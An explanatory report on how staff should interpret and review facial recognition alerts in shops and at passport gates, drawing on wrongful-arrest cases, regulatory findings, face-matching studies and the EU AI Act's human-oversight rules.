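A wrongful arrest in Nevada shows how much harm can result when people treat a percentage as certainty. In September 2023, security guards at the Peppermill Casino in Reno detained Jason Killinger, a truck driver who often gambled there. The casino's software had matched him to a man banned for sleeping on the premises.

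In *Complaint*, the lawsuit she filed for Killinger, Keyser-Cooper (2025) gives his side and quotes the police officer's body camera footage. By this account, a guard looked at Killinger's driving licence, apologised and let him go. Moments later, other guards handcuffed him. They told the officer that the software had found a 100 percent match. The officer repeated this to colleagues and told his supervisor that the casino's "software is pretty cool".

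A records check showed that both men's licences were valid. The licences gave different heights, weights, ages and eye colours. The officer suspected that one man had obtained two genuine licences through a contact at the licensing agency, and arrested Killinger. Fingerprints taken at the jail proved that Killinger was who he said he was.

Another reason the officer doubted the licence, according to Biometric Update's *Civil liberties groups join lawsuit over Reno PD reliance on third-party LFR match*, was that he thought Killinger's height was a couple of inches different from the one on it. He has also said that he was following police policy and had made such arrests many times before. A former Reno police chief said it was not essential to train officers on the software.

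Accounts of the number differ. CDLLife's *Trucker wrongly detained through casino’s AI identification software...* gives 99.9 percent, so it is unclear whether the screen showed "100 percent" or somebody rounded up. If the number was a similarity score, neither figure would have been the chance that Killinger was the banned man.

The casino's record suggests a much lower chance. Biometric Update's *Reno PD liability in facial recognition arrest lawsuit comes down to training* reports that the security director put the false positive rate at around 10 percent, apparently meaning the share of alerts that were wrong. A former guard said under oath that it was closer to 50 percent. He said he had received up to a dozen false alerts a day with scores of 100 percent, some showing people who looked nothing alike. If he is right, casino staff had ample evidence that "100 percent" did not mean a certain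 match.

The casino has settled with Killinger, but his case against the city and the officer is still before the court. The American Civil Liberties Union and the Innocence Project have told the court that a similarity score measures how alike two faces appear, not the probability of an identification. Biometric Update, a trade publication, agrees on this but disputes other parts of their argument.

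People who are certain of a match also can't learn from further evidence. In Bayes' rule, a probability of 100 percent means infinite odds, which no licence can reduce. Suppose instead that 90 percent of the casino's alerts were right, so the odds were 9 to 1 that Killinger was the banned man, and that an innocent lookalike is 100 times as likely as the banned man to produce a valid licence in another name. The licence would then cut the odds to 0.09 to 1, or a probability of about 8 percent. The figure of 100 is invented, but even much weaker evidence would have justified further checks.

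Reporters can make a similar mistake. Police in Jacksonville, Florida, wrongly arrested Jalil Richardson over a stolen car. Biometric Update's *With wrongful arrests, Jacksonville police show how not to use facial recognition* repeated a report that the software had identified him "at 85 percent accuracy". Accuracy is measured over many comparisons, so a figure for one man's photograph was more likely a similarity score.

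### A shop alert, written badly and well

Here is how a badly designed screen might present the shop's alert with a score of 90:

> **90% MATCH**
>
> **KNOWN THIEF IN STORE**
>
> **System accuracy: 99.98%**
>
> **Remove immediately**

The first line turns a score into a percentage, which the guard will probably read as the chance that the alert is right. That chance is actually 12 percent. The second line states as fact what he has to check. The third gives an accuracy percentage but not what it is a percentage of, and the last leaves him no decision to make.

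A better version would look like this, with the two photographs side by side at the same size:

> **Possible match. Compare the faces.**
>
> **Customer: main entrance, 14:32 today**
>
> **Watchlist photo: taken March 2026**
>
> **Lower band: 5 of the last 51 alerts in this band were right.**
>
> **This alert does not prove who the customer is.**

The support for these lines varies a good deal:

| Line | Reason for it | Support |
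|---|---|---|
| "Possible match. Compare the faces." | Asks for a check before any action | Untested on guards; changing to words did not improve use of the aid in Bartlett and McCarley's dot task |
| Customer's photo, place and time | Helps the guard find the right customer | Reports of staff stopping the wrong person; no experiment |
| Date of the watchlist photo | Warns that the person's appearance may have changed | People do worse on tests with older photographs; showing the date is untested |
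| "Lower band" | Separates weak alerts from strong ones | Scores helped Mueller and colleagues' participants adjust their confidence; bands are untested with faces |
| "5 of the last 51" | Gives the chance that an alert is right | People reason better with counts than with percentages; the effect on checking faces is untested |
| "Does not prove who the customer is" | Leaves room for other evidence | Matches US police guidance; untested as a screen warning |

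The customer's photograph matters because staff can stop the wrong person even when the alert is correct. TechRadar's *‘Shaking from head to toe’* describes a woman whom shop staff stopped because the system had flagged the people walking in behind her. The guard could have avoided this by checking that the new photograph showed the woman in front of him before comparing it with the watchlist.

The last line follows the wording of police policies. According to Biometric Update's *Nevada facial recognition project draws scrutiny over privacy, police oversight*, a template from the US Bureau of Justice Assistance describes search results as advisory and not a positive identification. A guard who sees the same sentence on every alert may soon stop reading it, so the shop shouldn't rely on it to prevent mistakes.

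The better alert leaves out the raw score, which looks like a percentage, because the band and the count already show that the alert is weak. A passport officer, who sees acceptances as well as refusals, would need a different screen. The experiment with Londoners supports showing her the score with the threshold marked. Neither screen shows separate rates for demographic groups, because that would mean guessing each person's group.

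For an alert in the upper band, the count would change to "31 of the last 35". A guard might take this as permission to stop checking, although 4 of those 35 alerts were about innocent customers. He might also stop responding to lower-band alerts altogether. If head office is content for guards to ignore those alerts, it should raise the threshold to 92.5 so that the system no longer sends them. The shop would then get about 35 alerts in ten days instead of 86, but the system would miss about 9 of the 40 visits by listed people instead of 4.

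## Writing the procedure for a match and for a non-match

A guard whose screen shows "Possible match. Compare the faces" still needs to know whether anyone else has to agree with him and what he may do to the customer. If his employer hasn't settled these questions, he has to decide while the customer is walking away. The procedure's writer has seven decisions to make, and the right choices differ between a shop alert and a refusal at a passport gate.

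| Decision | Shop alert | Refusal at the gate |
|---|---|---|
| Who reviews it, with what training | Staff who did well on a face-matching test | The officer on duty, then a specialist if doubt remains |
| How much time they have | As long as they need, even if the customer leaves | No target time for refused travellers |
| Whether they judge before seeing the verdict | Not possible for the guard who gets the alert | Possible at a staffed desk |
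| Whether a second person judges | Yes, without hearing the first answer | Yes, if a new photograph also fails |
| Which other facts they check | Clothing, entrance and time of arrival | The passport's chip and a second document |
| What they may say or do | Speak to the customer in private, without accusing or searching | Take another photograph |
| How the person can contest it | A written note with the time and number of the alert | A manual check by another officer |

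### Who should review a match

The most relevant evidence comes from a 2015 study of Australian passport staff, *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*. The task copied a check used to detect people who apply for a passport under a second name. The software searched more than a million passport photographs and returned the eight that looked most like the applicant. In half of these lists, one of the eight was an older photograph of the applicant. The reviewer had to pick it out or say that it wasn't there.

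In the first experiment, 36 students worked without a time limit. They got only 45 percent of the lists right for applicants in their forties, 41 percent for teenagers and young adults, and 39 percent for children. The second experiment compared three groups, who had up to 18 seconds for each list.

| Group | People | Lists judged correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Students and members of the public | 48 | 47.6% |
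| Passport officers with a little training | 24 | 48.1% |
| Specialist facial examiners | 7 | 69.1% |

Individual scores across both groups of staff ranged from 20 to 85 percent. Someone who said "not there" half of the time and otherwise picked a face at random would get about 28 percent right. The ordinary officers had between two months and 26 years of service, and the longer-serving ones did no better than the newer ones.

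The examiners did better mainly because they chose the wrong face less often. When the applicant was in the list, they picked somebody else about 20 percentage points less often than the other groups did, but they were just as likely to say the applicant wasn't there. If this carries over to a shop, specialists would do more to prevent wrongful accusations than to catch extra offenders.

The study had only seven examiners, so their average could plausibly be anywhere from 53 to 85 percent. White and colleagues also could not determine why the examiners did better. The examiners had more training and spent more of each day working with faces, but they also got feedback and discussed cases with coworkers, and people who were good at the work may have been more likely to stay in it.

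An agency needs to know separately how often its reviewers miss a fraud and how often they pick out an innocent person. White and colleagues suggest estimating the accuracy of a whole system by halving the software's test score, since reviewers get about half of the lists wrong. This is too simple because the 50 percent combines lists that contain the applicant with lists that don't, and in real work very few do (the paper cites an estimate that one passport application in 400 is fraudulent). The software was also early by today's standards, and a shop guard's error rate could be much lower because he sees one candidate instead of eight.

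### What specialists cost

The example shop gets eight or nine alerts a day, far too few to justify a specialist on the premises, but a central team could serve many shops. Facewatch's customers received about 1,643 alerts a day in the first half of 2026, according to IBTimes UK. At two minutes each, that is 55 hours of work a day, or about eight people working seven-hour shifts. The team would have to be larger in practice, because alerts come in bursts and an answer is useless once the customer has left.

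Hurrying the specialists could waste part of the money spent on them. White and colleagues cite earlier studies in which examiners' advantage was clearest when they had more time and good photographs, both of which are lacking at a shop doorway.

A cheaper option is to pick reviewers from existing staff with a face-matching test, as White and colleagues recommend. Short training courses have improved accuracy by around 6 percent or not at all, whereas the best and worst passport staff in this study were 65 points apart. Part of that gap is luck, so testing people twice with different faces would be sensible. The shop also needs someone who scored well on every shift.

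Guards still need training to learn what an alert means and what they are allowed to do. The most promising way to improve their ability to match faces is to tell them after each practice pair whether they were right. White and colleagues cite two studies in which this feedback helped, but warn that nobody had tested the published training guidelines as a whole and that some of the recommended methods did not work.

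Border agencies have a stronger case for using specialists, because a mistake can do more harm and the traveller can wait. At the Australian passport office, ordinary officers passed suspicious applications to examiners. This protects innocent applicants from a hasty accusation, but it can't catch frauds that the first officer missed, because the examiners never see them.

### Judging before the verdict

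At a staffed passport desk, the screen can hide the software's result until the officer has pressed "same" or "different". The result then can't influence her answer for that traveller, and the agency gets a record of her own judgement. If she and the software agree that the faces match, the traveller goes through. If they disagree, she takes another photograph.

The evidence for having staff judge the faces before they see the verdict is indirect. Wrong verdicts clearly sway people, but judging first may not be enough protection. The Londoners in Mueller and colleagues' study judged first, and those who then saw only a verdict still leaned towards "match". Neither that study nor Hua and colleagues' included a group that saw the verdict first, so they can't show how much the order matters.

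A guard can't judge whether two faces match before learning the software's result, because he learns it from the alert. A central team could, if half of the pairs it received were ones that the software had not matched. Reviewers then couldn't infer the software's result from the fact that they had received a pair. Adding these pairs would double the team's work.

### A second reviewer

A second guard should give his answer before he hears the first guard's, because the first answer could sway him as much as the software's result could. The procedure must also cover what happens when the two guards disagree.

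The table uses the shop's 86 alerts in ten days, of which 36 are correct. It assumes each reviewer is as accurate as Edakoth and colleagues' untrained reviewers, who recognised 67 percent of true matches and wrongly accepted 21 percent of the false matches that had passed strict thresholds.

| Rule | Innocent customers approached, of 50 | Listed people approached, of 36 |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer decides | 10 or 11 | 24 |
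| Two reviewers must both say "same" | 2 | 16 |
| A third decides when two disagree | 6 | 27 |

Requiring two people to agree protects innocent customers best but lets more listed people stay. Adding a third person reduces both kinds of mistake compared with a single reviewer, but the shop would have to find that person for about 33 of the 86 alerts. If a shop considers a wrongful accusation much the worse mistake, the two-person rule is the better choice.

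These figures assume that the reviewers make their mistakes independently, but some lookalikes will fool both. If the second reviewer accepted half of the false alerts that the first had accepted, they would approach five innocent customers instead of two. If he copied the first, the second review would add nothing. White and colleagues cite a study in which working in groups improved face matching, but the pairs in Dowsett and colleagues' study improved less than they would have if their errors had been independent.

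### Approaching the wrong person after a correct alert

Sometimes the software and the reviewers correctly identify a person who enters, but staff then approach someone else. Sainsbury's has given this explanation for several ejections in 2026.

The Independent's *Sainsbury’s shopper felt like a ‘criminal’ after facial recognition error* reports that on 27 January, staff at the Elephant and Castle store told Warren Rajah to leave and took his shopping. The alert was about another man, who was on the list and in the store at the same time. In August, IBTimes UK dated the incident to September, and Retail Gazette's *Sainsbury’s pauses AI facial recognition cameras after shopper wrongly ejected* dated it to February. The January date is more likely because it comes from an early report that includes an interview and gives the exact day.

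The SmarterArticles blog post *Facial Recognition in Shops* (2026) describes an employee looking back and forth between a phone and Rajah's face, then nodding to her colleagues. If that is accurate, the staff did compare the faces, so a rule that only told them to compare would not have prevented the mistake.

The next case was on 6 August, according to LBC's *Sainsbury's suspends facial recognition technology at south London branch*. Two managers refused to serve Matt Arnold at a self-service checkout in East Dulwich because of an incident earlier that week. Sainsbury's and Facewatch say that the software had correctly flagged someone else. Arnold says that as he left he saw his own face on a monitor with a red circle around it, which the companies' published statements don't explain. The monitor may circle faces for other reasons, or staff may have called up the wrong picture, but he would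 also have seen this if the alert had been about him. The stored alert, with its photograph and time, should show whether it was.

In November, staff at Sainsbury's Bromley store ejected Monia Indge after confusing her with someone the facial recognition system had flagged, as Tech Times UK's *Terminal Cancer Patient Wrongly Banned From Sainsbury's Over Facial Recognition Blunder* (2026) reports. Head Topics' *Sainsbury's Facial Recognition Error Bans Terminal Cancer Patient for Life* adds that a known shoplifter had come in at the same time. It also blames the software for the match, which Facewatch, the system's supplier, denies. Sainsbury's switched off the alerts at the store and retrained the staff. The alerts were on again by the time of TechRadar's *Sainsbury’s 'dangerous' facial recognition is back, months after ejecting an innocent shopper*.

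### Alerts that last an hour

Alerts can stay on Sainsbury's staff devices for up to an hour, according to IBTimes UK's *Sainsbury's Facial Recognition Failure*, which makes it easier to pick the wrong person. If the example shop is open for 15 hours, about 330 more people come in during the hour after an alert. Suppose a guard who goes by the face alone would mistake one in 200 of them for the person in the alert. He would then see one or two such people over the hour, but usually none in the first five minutes, when only about 28 people come in. After an hour, the person who set off the alert may also have left, and then anyone the guard approaches is the wrong person.

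Staff can avoid most of this by treating the alert as two questions. The reviewer asks whether the photograph from the door shows the person on the watchlist. The guard on the shop floor asks whether the customer in front of him is the person in the photograph from the door. The guard's question is much easier, because the photograph is a few minutes old and the customer is still wearing the same clothes. He needs these things to answer it:

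- a full-length picture from the door, as well as the close-up of the face
- the time and the entrance
- a colleague who can follow the person on CCTV from the door to the aisle
- an alert that disappears after five or ten minutes unless somebody has the person in view
- a rule that nobody approaches a customer whom they can't link to the picture

If the two people in Bromley really did come in together, the entrance and time would not have been enough to tell them apart, but a full-length picture might have been. A full-length picture might also have been enough in Rajah's case if he and the other man were dressed differently, but the reports don't include that detail.

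The guard's errors make even a strong alert less useful. In the shop's upper band, 31 of 35 alerts are right. If staff link the alert to the wrong customer one time in ten, only about 28 of the 35 people they approach are on the list.

An investigation into a wrong result from these systems should look beyond human error, even if Sampson, the Facewatch director, is right that the error is always human. The retailer sets, and can change, how long an alert lasts, what picture the guard gets and how many people have to agree.

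### Checking other facts and deciding what to do

A reviewer should also look for facts that don't depend on the face. In the case reported in Liberty Investigates' *Facial recognition error prompts police to arrest Asian man for burglary*, the burglary had taken place 100 miles away. Asking where a suspect was at the time is basic police work, and it is most useful when the only other evidence is a resemblance.

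Arnold pointed out that shoplifters don't usually scan a trolley full of shopping and swipe a loyalty card, and IBTimes UK reports that a friend came back and paid for the same goods. This is good evidence that he wasn't stealing that day, but weaker evidence that he wasn't on the list, because a banned person may also come back and pay. A different name on the loyalty card would be better evidence, if the shop knows the banned person's name. Still, staff had no reason to rush with a customer who was calmly paying, and they could have used the time to check the alert.

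A match can also be correct when the watchlist entry is wrong. In April 2025, a B&M store in Cardiff told Byron Long that he was barred for stealing £75 worth of goods on an earlier visit. CCTV confirmed that he had bought and paid for one packet of cat treats on that visit, SmarterArticles reports. Comparing faces more carefully would not catch such a mistake. Someone other than the person who reports a theft has to check the evidence before the shop adds a face to the list, and the guard needs to see what the entry is based on.

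What staff may do should depend on how strong the evidence is and how easily they could undo the harm. In the example shop, only about 5 of 51 lower-band alerts are right, so the most a guard should do about one is to keep an eye on the customer or offer to help him. For an upper-band alert that two people have confirmed, a manager could ask for a word away from the other customers. He might say:

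> "Our system has suggested that you may be someone we've asked not to shop here. It can be wrong, and so can we. May I check a couple of details with you?"

An alert alone should never be a reason to search a customer, hold him or take his shopping. If he declines to talk, the manager still has to decide whether the evidence is good enough to ask him to leave. Staff will find it much easier to apologise to an innocent customer for a quiet question than for escorting him to the door.

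### How a customer can contest the decision

Rajah had to send Facewatch a copy of his passport and a photograph of himself to learn that he wasn't on its database. Gazzetta.gr's *Βρετανία* reports that Indge got automated replies and reference numbers, and a letter of apology only after she wrote to the chief executive of Sainsbury's.

In both cases, a manager could have seen the mistake within minutes by comparing the door photograph in the alert with the customer. The procedure should require a manager who was not involved to make this comparison as soon as a customer objects, and before anyone asks the customer for identification. Searching Facewatch's database can show that Rajah was never on the list, but not why the staff chose him.

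Staff should give the customer a note with the time, the store, the alert number and the name of a person to contact. They also need to save the pictures immediately. Facewatch keeps photographs of the faces it detects for up to seven days, according to TechRadar, so if a customer takes a week to find the right address, the photographs may be gone before the complaint arrives.

If the mistake was in the watchlist, the shop has to correct the entry everywhere other stores can see it. IBTimes UK's *Sainsbury's Facing Scrutiny Over 200-Store Facial Recognition Expansion After Misidentification Chaos* reports that Sainsbury's records reported misidentifications and uses them to review how staff handle alerts. These records are useful, but they leave out misidentified customers who walk away without complaining.

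### Rite Aid and Foodstuffs North Island

Two regulators have described what happened when retailers used face recognition under very different procedures. In December 2023, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) brought a complaint against Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain that used the technology in hundreds of stores between 2012 and 2020. In June 2025, New Zealand's Privacy Commissioner published an inquiry into a seven-month trial in 25 Foodstuffs North Island supermarkets.

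| | Rite Aid, according to the FTC | Foodstuffs North Island, according to the Commissioner |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | Store staff did not see the score behind an alert | Raised from 90 to 92.5 percent during the trial |
| Watchlist | Tens of thousands of people, with many poor photographs | Each store kept its own list, without sharing it |
| Staff instructions | Little training on false alerts; staff followed, searched and ejected customers | Only trained staff handled alerts |
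| Two-person check | The complaint describes none | Two trained people had to confirm a match |
| Misidentifications | Thousands of false alerts | Nine known cases |

At Rite Aid, one watchlist entry produced over 900 alerts in five days, in more than 130 stores from New York to Los Angeles, which is more stores than anyone could have visited in that time. Rite Aid could have stopped this with a simple rule that suspended any entry after staff had rejected a few of its alerts, or when it produced alerts in distant places on the same day. The company later required staff to report bad matches, but the FTC says it did not make sure they did.

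Rite Aid settled the case but disputed the allegations, saying they concerned a pilot programme in a limited number of stores that it had ended years earlier. The order banned it from using face recognition for surveillance for five years and required it to delete the photographs and any algorithms built from them. If it uses such a system again, it must tell customers, test the system and investigate complaints.

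The New Zealand system gave 1,742 alerts, and staff confirmed 1,208 (69 percent). The Commissioner found that the trial intruded heavily on privacy but complied with the law because of its safeguards. The two-person check did not prevent a mistake in Rotorua, where staff told a customer, Te Ani Solomon, to leave even though she offered to show identification. The company attributed this to human error.

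The comparison favours the New Zealand procedure, but it can't show how much the two-person check contributed. Foodstuffs also used newer software and a more restricted watchlist, and it knew the regulator was watching. The nine cases are only those that came to light, and staff confirmation does not prove that the other 1,208 matches were right.

### When the gate refuses a traveller

In the passport example, the gate refuses 210 of 10,000 travellers, and only 10 of them are impostors. The other 200 may have looked down, worn a hat or have an old passport photograph. The officer should start by fixing the photograph, and can say so:

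> "The gate couldn't match your photo. This happens to about two in every hundred people. Please take off your hat and look straight at the camera."

This takes about 20 seconds, or little more than an hour of work for all 210. How much it narrows the search depends on how many honest travellers pass the second time:

| Honest travellers who pass on the second photograph | People still refused | Impostors among them |
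|---|---|---|
| None | 210 | 1 in 21 |
| Half | 110 | 1 in 11 |
| Three-quarters | 60 | 1 in 6 |
| 98 percent | 14 | 5 in 7 |

The last row applies only if the second attempt is completely independent of the first and has the same 2 percent false non-match rate. The attempts won't be independent, because whatever caused the first refusal, such as a ten-year-old passport photograph, can also cause the second. So even a second refusal is weak grounds for suspicion, and the officer has to change something, such as the lighting or the traveller's pose, before trying again.

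A retry also gives an impostor another chance. If he carries a random passport, his chance of passing rises only from 0.1 to 0.2 percent. But if he has chosen the best match from 1,000 passports, he may have fallen just short of the threshold, and a better photograph of him could pass. Suppose the gate stops four such impostors, then accepts one of them on the retry, along with 150 honest travellers. About one in 150 people accepted on the second attempt would then be an impostor, compared with one in 1,550 on the first. The officer should therefore compare the faces herself when a retry succeeds, and should not allow repeated retries.

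If the second photograph fails to match, the officer checks the passport. She can read its chip, whose digital signature shows whether anyone has altered the data. This check won't expose a man travelling on someone else's genuine passport, so she also needs evidence that links the traveller to the name, such as a driving licence with a different photograph.

She should compare the faces too, but this comparison isn't reliable enough to decide the case alone. At the Sydney passport officers' error rates, an officer checking the 60 people in the third row would wrongly reject 3 of the 50 honest travellers and let through one or two of the 10 impostors. She would probably make more errors than that, since the faces that fail twice are likely to be difficult. A second officer or a specialist should see the remaining cases before anyone accuses the traveller.

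Howard and colleagues warn that operators may learn to explain away non-matches, and this risk is greatest when the procedure calls refusals routine. The officer should therefore admit a refused traveller only for a positive reason, such as a successful photograph or a second document, and not on a guess that the light was bad. The officer should also record the reason.

In the shop, a non-match makes no sound, so staff have nothing to review. They should know that a customer who triggers no alert may still be on the list, since the system misses 4 of the 40 visits by listed people. A guard who recognises a banned customer himself can act on that, using the same checks as for an alert.

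### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act requires some of these precautions for "high-risk" systems, including systems that identify people at a distance by searching for their faces in a database. A shop watchlist fits that description, although whether a shop may use one at all depends on other EU law, especially on data protection. The EU has postponed these requirements until 2 December 2027.

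Article 13 requires the supplier to provide instructions for the organisation that uses the system. These must state the system's level of accuracy, the measures used, and the circumstances that could make it fail. Where appropriate, they must also describe how it performs on particular groups of people and help users interpret its output. Giving only a figure such as "99.98 percent" would probably not meet these requirements.

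Article 14 requires suppliers to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. The overseers must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, remain aware of automation bias, overrule the system and stop it. For identification systems, nobody may act on a match unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it.

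The requirement for two people to check each match has exceptions. The list of high-risk biometric systems excludes those that only verify a person's claimed identity, so an ordinary passport gate doesn't need the two checks. Police, migration, border and asylum authorities may also do without the second person where EU or national law treats the requirement as disproportionate. The Act doesn't apply to British shops that use a system only in Britain.

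"Separately" is the important word for a shop in the EU. According to the Act's preamble, automatically logging each person's verification could be enough. Two guards who press "confirm" one after the other on the same screen would produce such a log, even if the second had already seen the first one's answer. A shop that wants two opinions should hide the first answer until the second guard has answered.

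The duty on automation bias also leaves much for the employer to do, because being aware of the bias may not help much on its own. Fysh and Bindemann warned students about wrong labels, but the labels still misled them.

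## Measuring the human and the machine together

An organisation can't work out from separate tests of its software and its staff how many mistakes will get past both. It has to show staff the software's own errors and count how many they catch. Edakoth and colleagues did this with their 801 untrained reviewers. The reviewers didn't see the software's verdict, so the results show how well people judge such faces before an alert has influenced them.

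### How many false matches reviewers catch

Reviewers accepted a larger share of the false matches that had passed strict thresholds, but the size of the increase varied among the four commercial algorithms (A to D) that produced the matches. The table gives the share of false matches that reviewers called "same". The percentages for individual algorithms are calculated from the sensitivity and criterion that Edakoth and colleagues published for each.

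| Range of FMR | All | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 8.5% | 6% | 7% | 11% | 10% |
| 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | 10% | 10% | 11% | 11% | 10% |
| 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a million | 21% | 16% | 24% | 29% | 17% |

False matches that pass a strict threshold are harder for a person to catch, because the two strangers closely resemble each other and a person comparing their photographs sees some of the same resemblance.

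A strict threshold still leaves far fewer errors in total. Out of 10 million comparisons between different people, these rates would give:

| Threshold set for an FMR of | False matches | Left after review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 10,000 | about 880 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 | about 115 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 100 | about 21 |

This assumes that reviewers would also accept 21 percent of the few pairs that pass a threshold of one in a million. The actual share is probably higher.

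Edakoth and colleagues suggest that buyers consider both how many errors an algorithm makes and how well people catch them. This is sensible, but their results are weak evidence for choosing between these four products. Each percentage for a single algorithm comes from about 200 reviewers who all saw the same three pairs of strangers, so one unusually similar pair could account for much of the gap between A and C. A buyer would need to test many more pairs from each algorithm.

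### The shop's alerts after review

Guards who did as well as these reviewers at the strictest setting would accept about 24 of the example shop's 36 right alerts and 10 or 11 of its 50 wrong ones. The alerts they accepted would be right 70 percent of the time, compared with 42 percent for all alerts. But they would also dismiss the other 12 right alerts. Together with the 4 visits that the software missed, 16 of the 40 visits by listed people would go unchallenged.

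Real guards may do worse than the people in the study. The shop's false alerts have passed a threshold of one in a million, which is stricter than any in the study, and Edakoth and colleagues expect people to catch fewer errors at such settings. The study's photographs were also well lit and taken from the front.

Guards also know that the software has declared a match. Fysh and Bindemann found that people generally did better on pairs labelled "unresolved" than on pairs labelled incorrectly, which suggests that overruling a wrong verdict is harder than judging without one. Suppose knowing about the match leads guards to accept 75 percent of correct alerts and 40 percent of wrong ones. They would then approach 27 listed people and 20 innocent customers, and only 57 percent of the alerts they accepted would be correct.

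The 67 percent figure could be too low for a shop, because Edakoth and colleagues chose true matches that scored only just above their strictest threshold and counted "I am not sure" as "different". A procedure that sends unsure cases to a second person might miss fewer listed people.

### What review has to beat

A manager deciding whether review is worthwhile should also compare it with using a stricter threshold. The next table uses the invented score curves for the shop. Its last row assumes that reviewers accept the same share of false matches at both thresholds.

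| What the shop does | Visits by listed people acted on, of 40 | Innocent customers approached |
|---|---|---|
| Follows every alert, threshold 87.5 | 36 | 50 |
| Reviews every alert, threshold 87.5 | 24 | 10 or 11 |
| Follows every alert, threshold 92.5 | 31 | 4 |
| Reviews every alert, threshold 92.5 | 21 | 1 |

Raising the threshold to 92.5 and skipping review catches more listed people than reviewing alerts at 87.5, and guards approach fewer innocent customers. Real cameras may produce less tidy curves, so a shop would have to check this with its own scores.

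Whether to review alerts at the stricter threshold depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. Suppose letting a listed person stay counts as 1 point and approaching an innocent customer counts as 5. Without review, the 9 missed visits and 4 wrong approaches total 29 points. With review, the total is about 23. But review would make the result worse if reviewers accepted more than about half of those 4 false alerts. Edakoth and colleagues found too few pairs at such strict settings to test them, so a shop has no published figure to rely on.

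### Testing before launch

The launch test should measure each member of staff separately, because a checker who is much less accurate than the software can lower their combined accuracy. Phillips, Jeckeln and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking the power of partnership*, worked out how large that gap can be. They used ratings from 73 people, including 27 forensic examiners and 32 students, who had judged 84 pairs of faces without seeing the software's scores. The five-point scale ran from surely the same person to surely different people. The researchers rescaled the software's scores to the same range and averaged them with each person's ratings.

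Phillips and colleagues measured accuracy as the *area under the curve* (AUC), which is the chance that a judge rates a randomly chosen same-person pair as more alike than a randomly chosen different-person pair. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect judgement gives 1. The software scored 0.947. Averaging a person's ratings with the software's generally raised accuracy if that person scored at least 0.855, and usually lowered it otherwise. When they combined ratings only for people above that threshold and used the software alone in place of the others, the mean score was 0.969.

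A person can be clearly worse than the software and still improve the result. The limit of 0.855 applies only to that software and those faces, and the researchers chose it using the same answers they then tested it on. Better software would leave less room for anyone to help.

The method of combining the answers matters too. In the experiments by Carragher and Hancock, people saw the verdict and made the final decision themselves, and did worse than the software alone. Phillips and colleagues did the combining by formula. A passport agency could test both methods before choosing one, along with the software alone and the officers alone. A fair test needs:

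- photographs from the cameras that the site will use
- strangers whom this version of the software really confuses, as well as easier pairs
- the screen that staff will see at work
- different faces with and without the verdict, swapped between members of staff so that neither condition gets the easier faces
- separate results for wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected pairs

### Why people miss rare impostors

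A test in which half of the travellers are impostors will probably make officers look more accurate than they are at work. In *Infrequent identity mismatches are frequently undetected*, Papesh and Goldinger (2014) found that volunteers missed about twice as large a share of mismatches when these were rare, which psychologists call the *low-prevalence effect*. The volunteers were comparing recent photographs with student identity cards up to seven years old, according to Medical Xpress (2014).

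People could miss rare mismatches because they stop looking too soon, or because they come to expect a match and accept less resemblance. Weatherford, Roberson and Erickson (2021), in *When experience does not promote expertise*, review evidence that mostly supports the second explanation. For instance, extra time to think has not removed the effect. Their own experiments also found that people changed how much resemblance they accepted, but people became worse at telling matches from mismatches too when either kind of pair was rare.

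Security work does not seem to protect people from the effect. One of these experiments compared members of the public with bar staff who check identity cards and with police, border officers and guards. The 704 participants watched a video of each person beside a passport photograph. Every group missed more mismatches when mismatches were rare. Participants did the test online and reported their own occupations, so no one was observed at work.

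Conversely, people wrongly rejected more matches when matches were rare. Only 5 in 51 of the shop's lower-band alerts are right, so a guard who gets used to dismissing them may also dismiss the correct ones.

Not every experiment has found that people miss more mismatches when mismatches are rare. In one, people caught mismatches about equally well whether 2 percent or half of the pairs were mismatched. Where the effect does occur, it may be larger at work than in the laboratory. The study *You shall not pass* estimates that fewer than 1 percent of passengers present a fake document, and warns that its own results, with 20 percent mismatches, probably understate real errors.

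### Seeded tests

An agency can't tell from ordinary work how many impostors an officer misses. In the example with lookalikes' passports, the gate accepts about six impostors among 10,000 travellers, but nobody knows which six. The agency can estimate the miss rate by *seeding*, or adding cases whose answers it already knows. At a staffed desk, it could send volunteers with passports belonging to people who look like them, or insert pairs of photographs into the officer's queue. Officers should know that tests happen but not which cases are tests.

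Seeding too many cases defeats the purpose of the test because impostors are no longer rare, but seeding very few means results take months. Suppose 20 officers each check 400 travellers a day, and one case in 200 is seeded. In five days they would face 200 seeded impostors in total. If they missed half, the margin of error would be about 7 percentage points. Each officer would have faced only ten, which is too few to judge officers individually. Seeding at this rate also makes impostors about eight times as common as in the example, so officers may miss more on days without tests.

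Seeding measures the low-prevalence effect but may not remove it. Weatherford and colleagues report that neither warnings nor bursts of frequent mismatches have removed it. In an earlier experiment, telling people whether each answer was right made the effect worse, perhaps because it showed them how rare mismatches were. An agency that wants to give feedback could give it in separate practice sessions with equal numbers of matches and mismatches.

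A shop needs to plant two kinds of test case. Volunteers on the watchlist test whether the software raises an alert and whether the guard accepts it. Photographs of consenting strangers whom the software mistakes for each other test whether reviewers reject a false alert. The software can perform worse in such a test than in an earlier evaluation. Police in Essex used paid actors to test a live system from the supplier Corsight. At the force's usual threshold, the system found 50.7 percent of the people on the watchlist, according to Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police pause*. The National Physical Laboratory's earlier test of Corsight software had found 89 percent.

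### What to log

A tally of alerts and approaches is not enough to tell a software error from a guard's error. The record of each case should include:

| Entry | What a manager can learn from it |
|---|---|
| Time, camera, software version and threshold | Whether results changed after somebody changed the system |
| Score and watchlist entry | Whether false alerts cluster near the threshold or on one entry |
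| Operator's first judgement, and whether the verdict was already visible | How well the operator compares faces unaided |
| Operator's final judgement | Whether the verdict changed the answer |
| Action, and which customer it involved | Whether staff approached the person in the alert |
| Truth, and how staff established it | Whether the software and the operator were right |

An officer can record an unaided judgement only before she sees the software's verdict. Suppose her judgement differs from the software's on 40 seeded cases, and the software is right on 30 of them. She then switches to its answer on 15 of those 30 (50%) and on 4 of the 10 where it is wrong (40%). Her final accuracy alone would not show that she follows good advice only slightly more often than bad.

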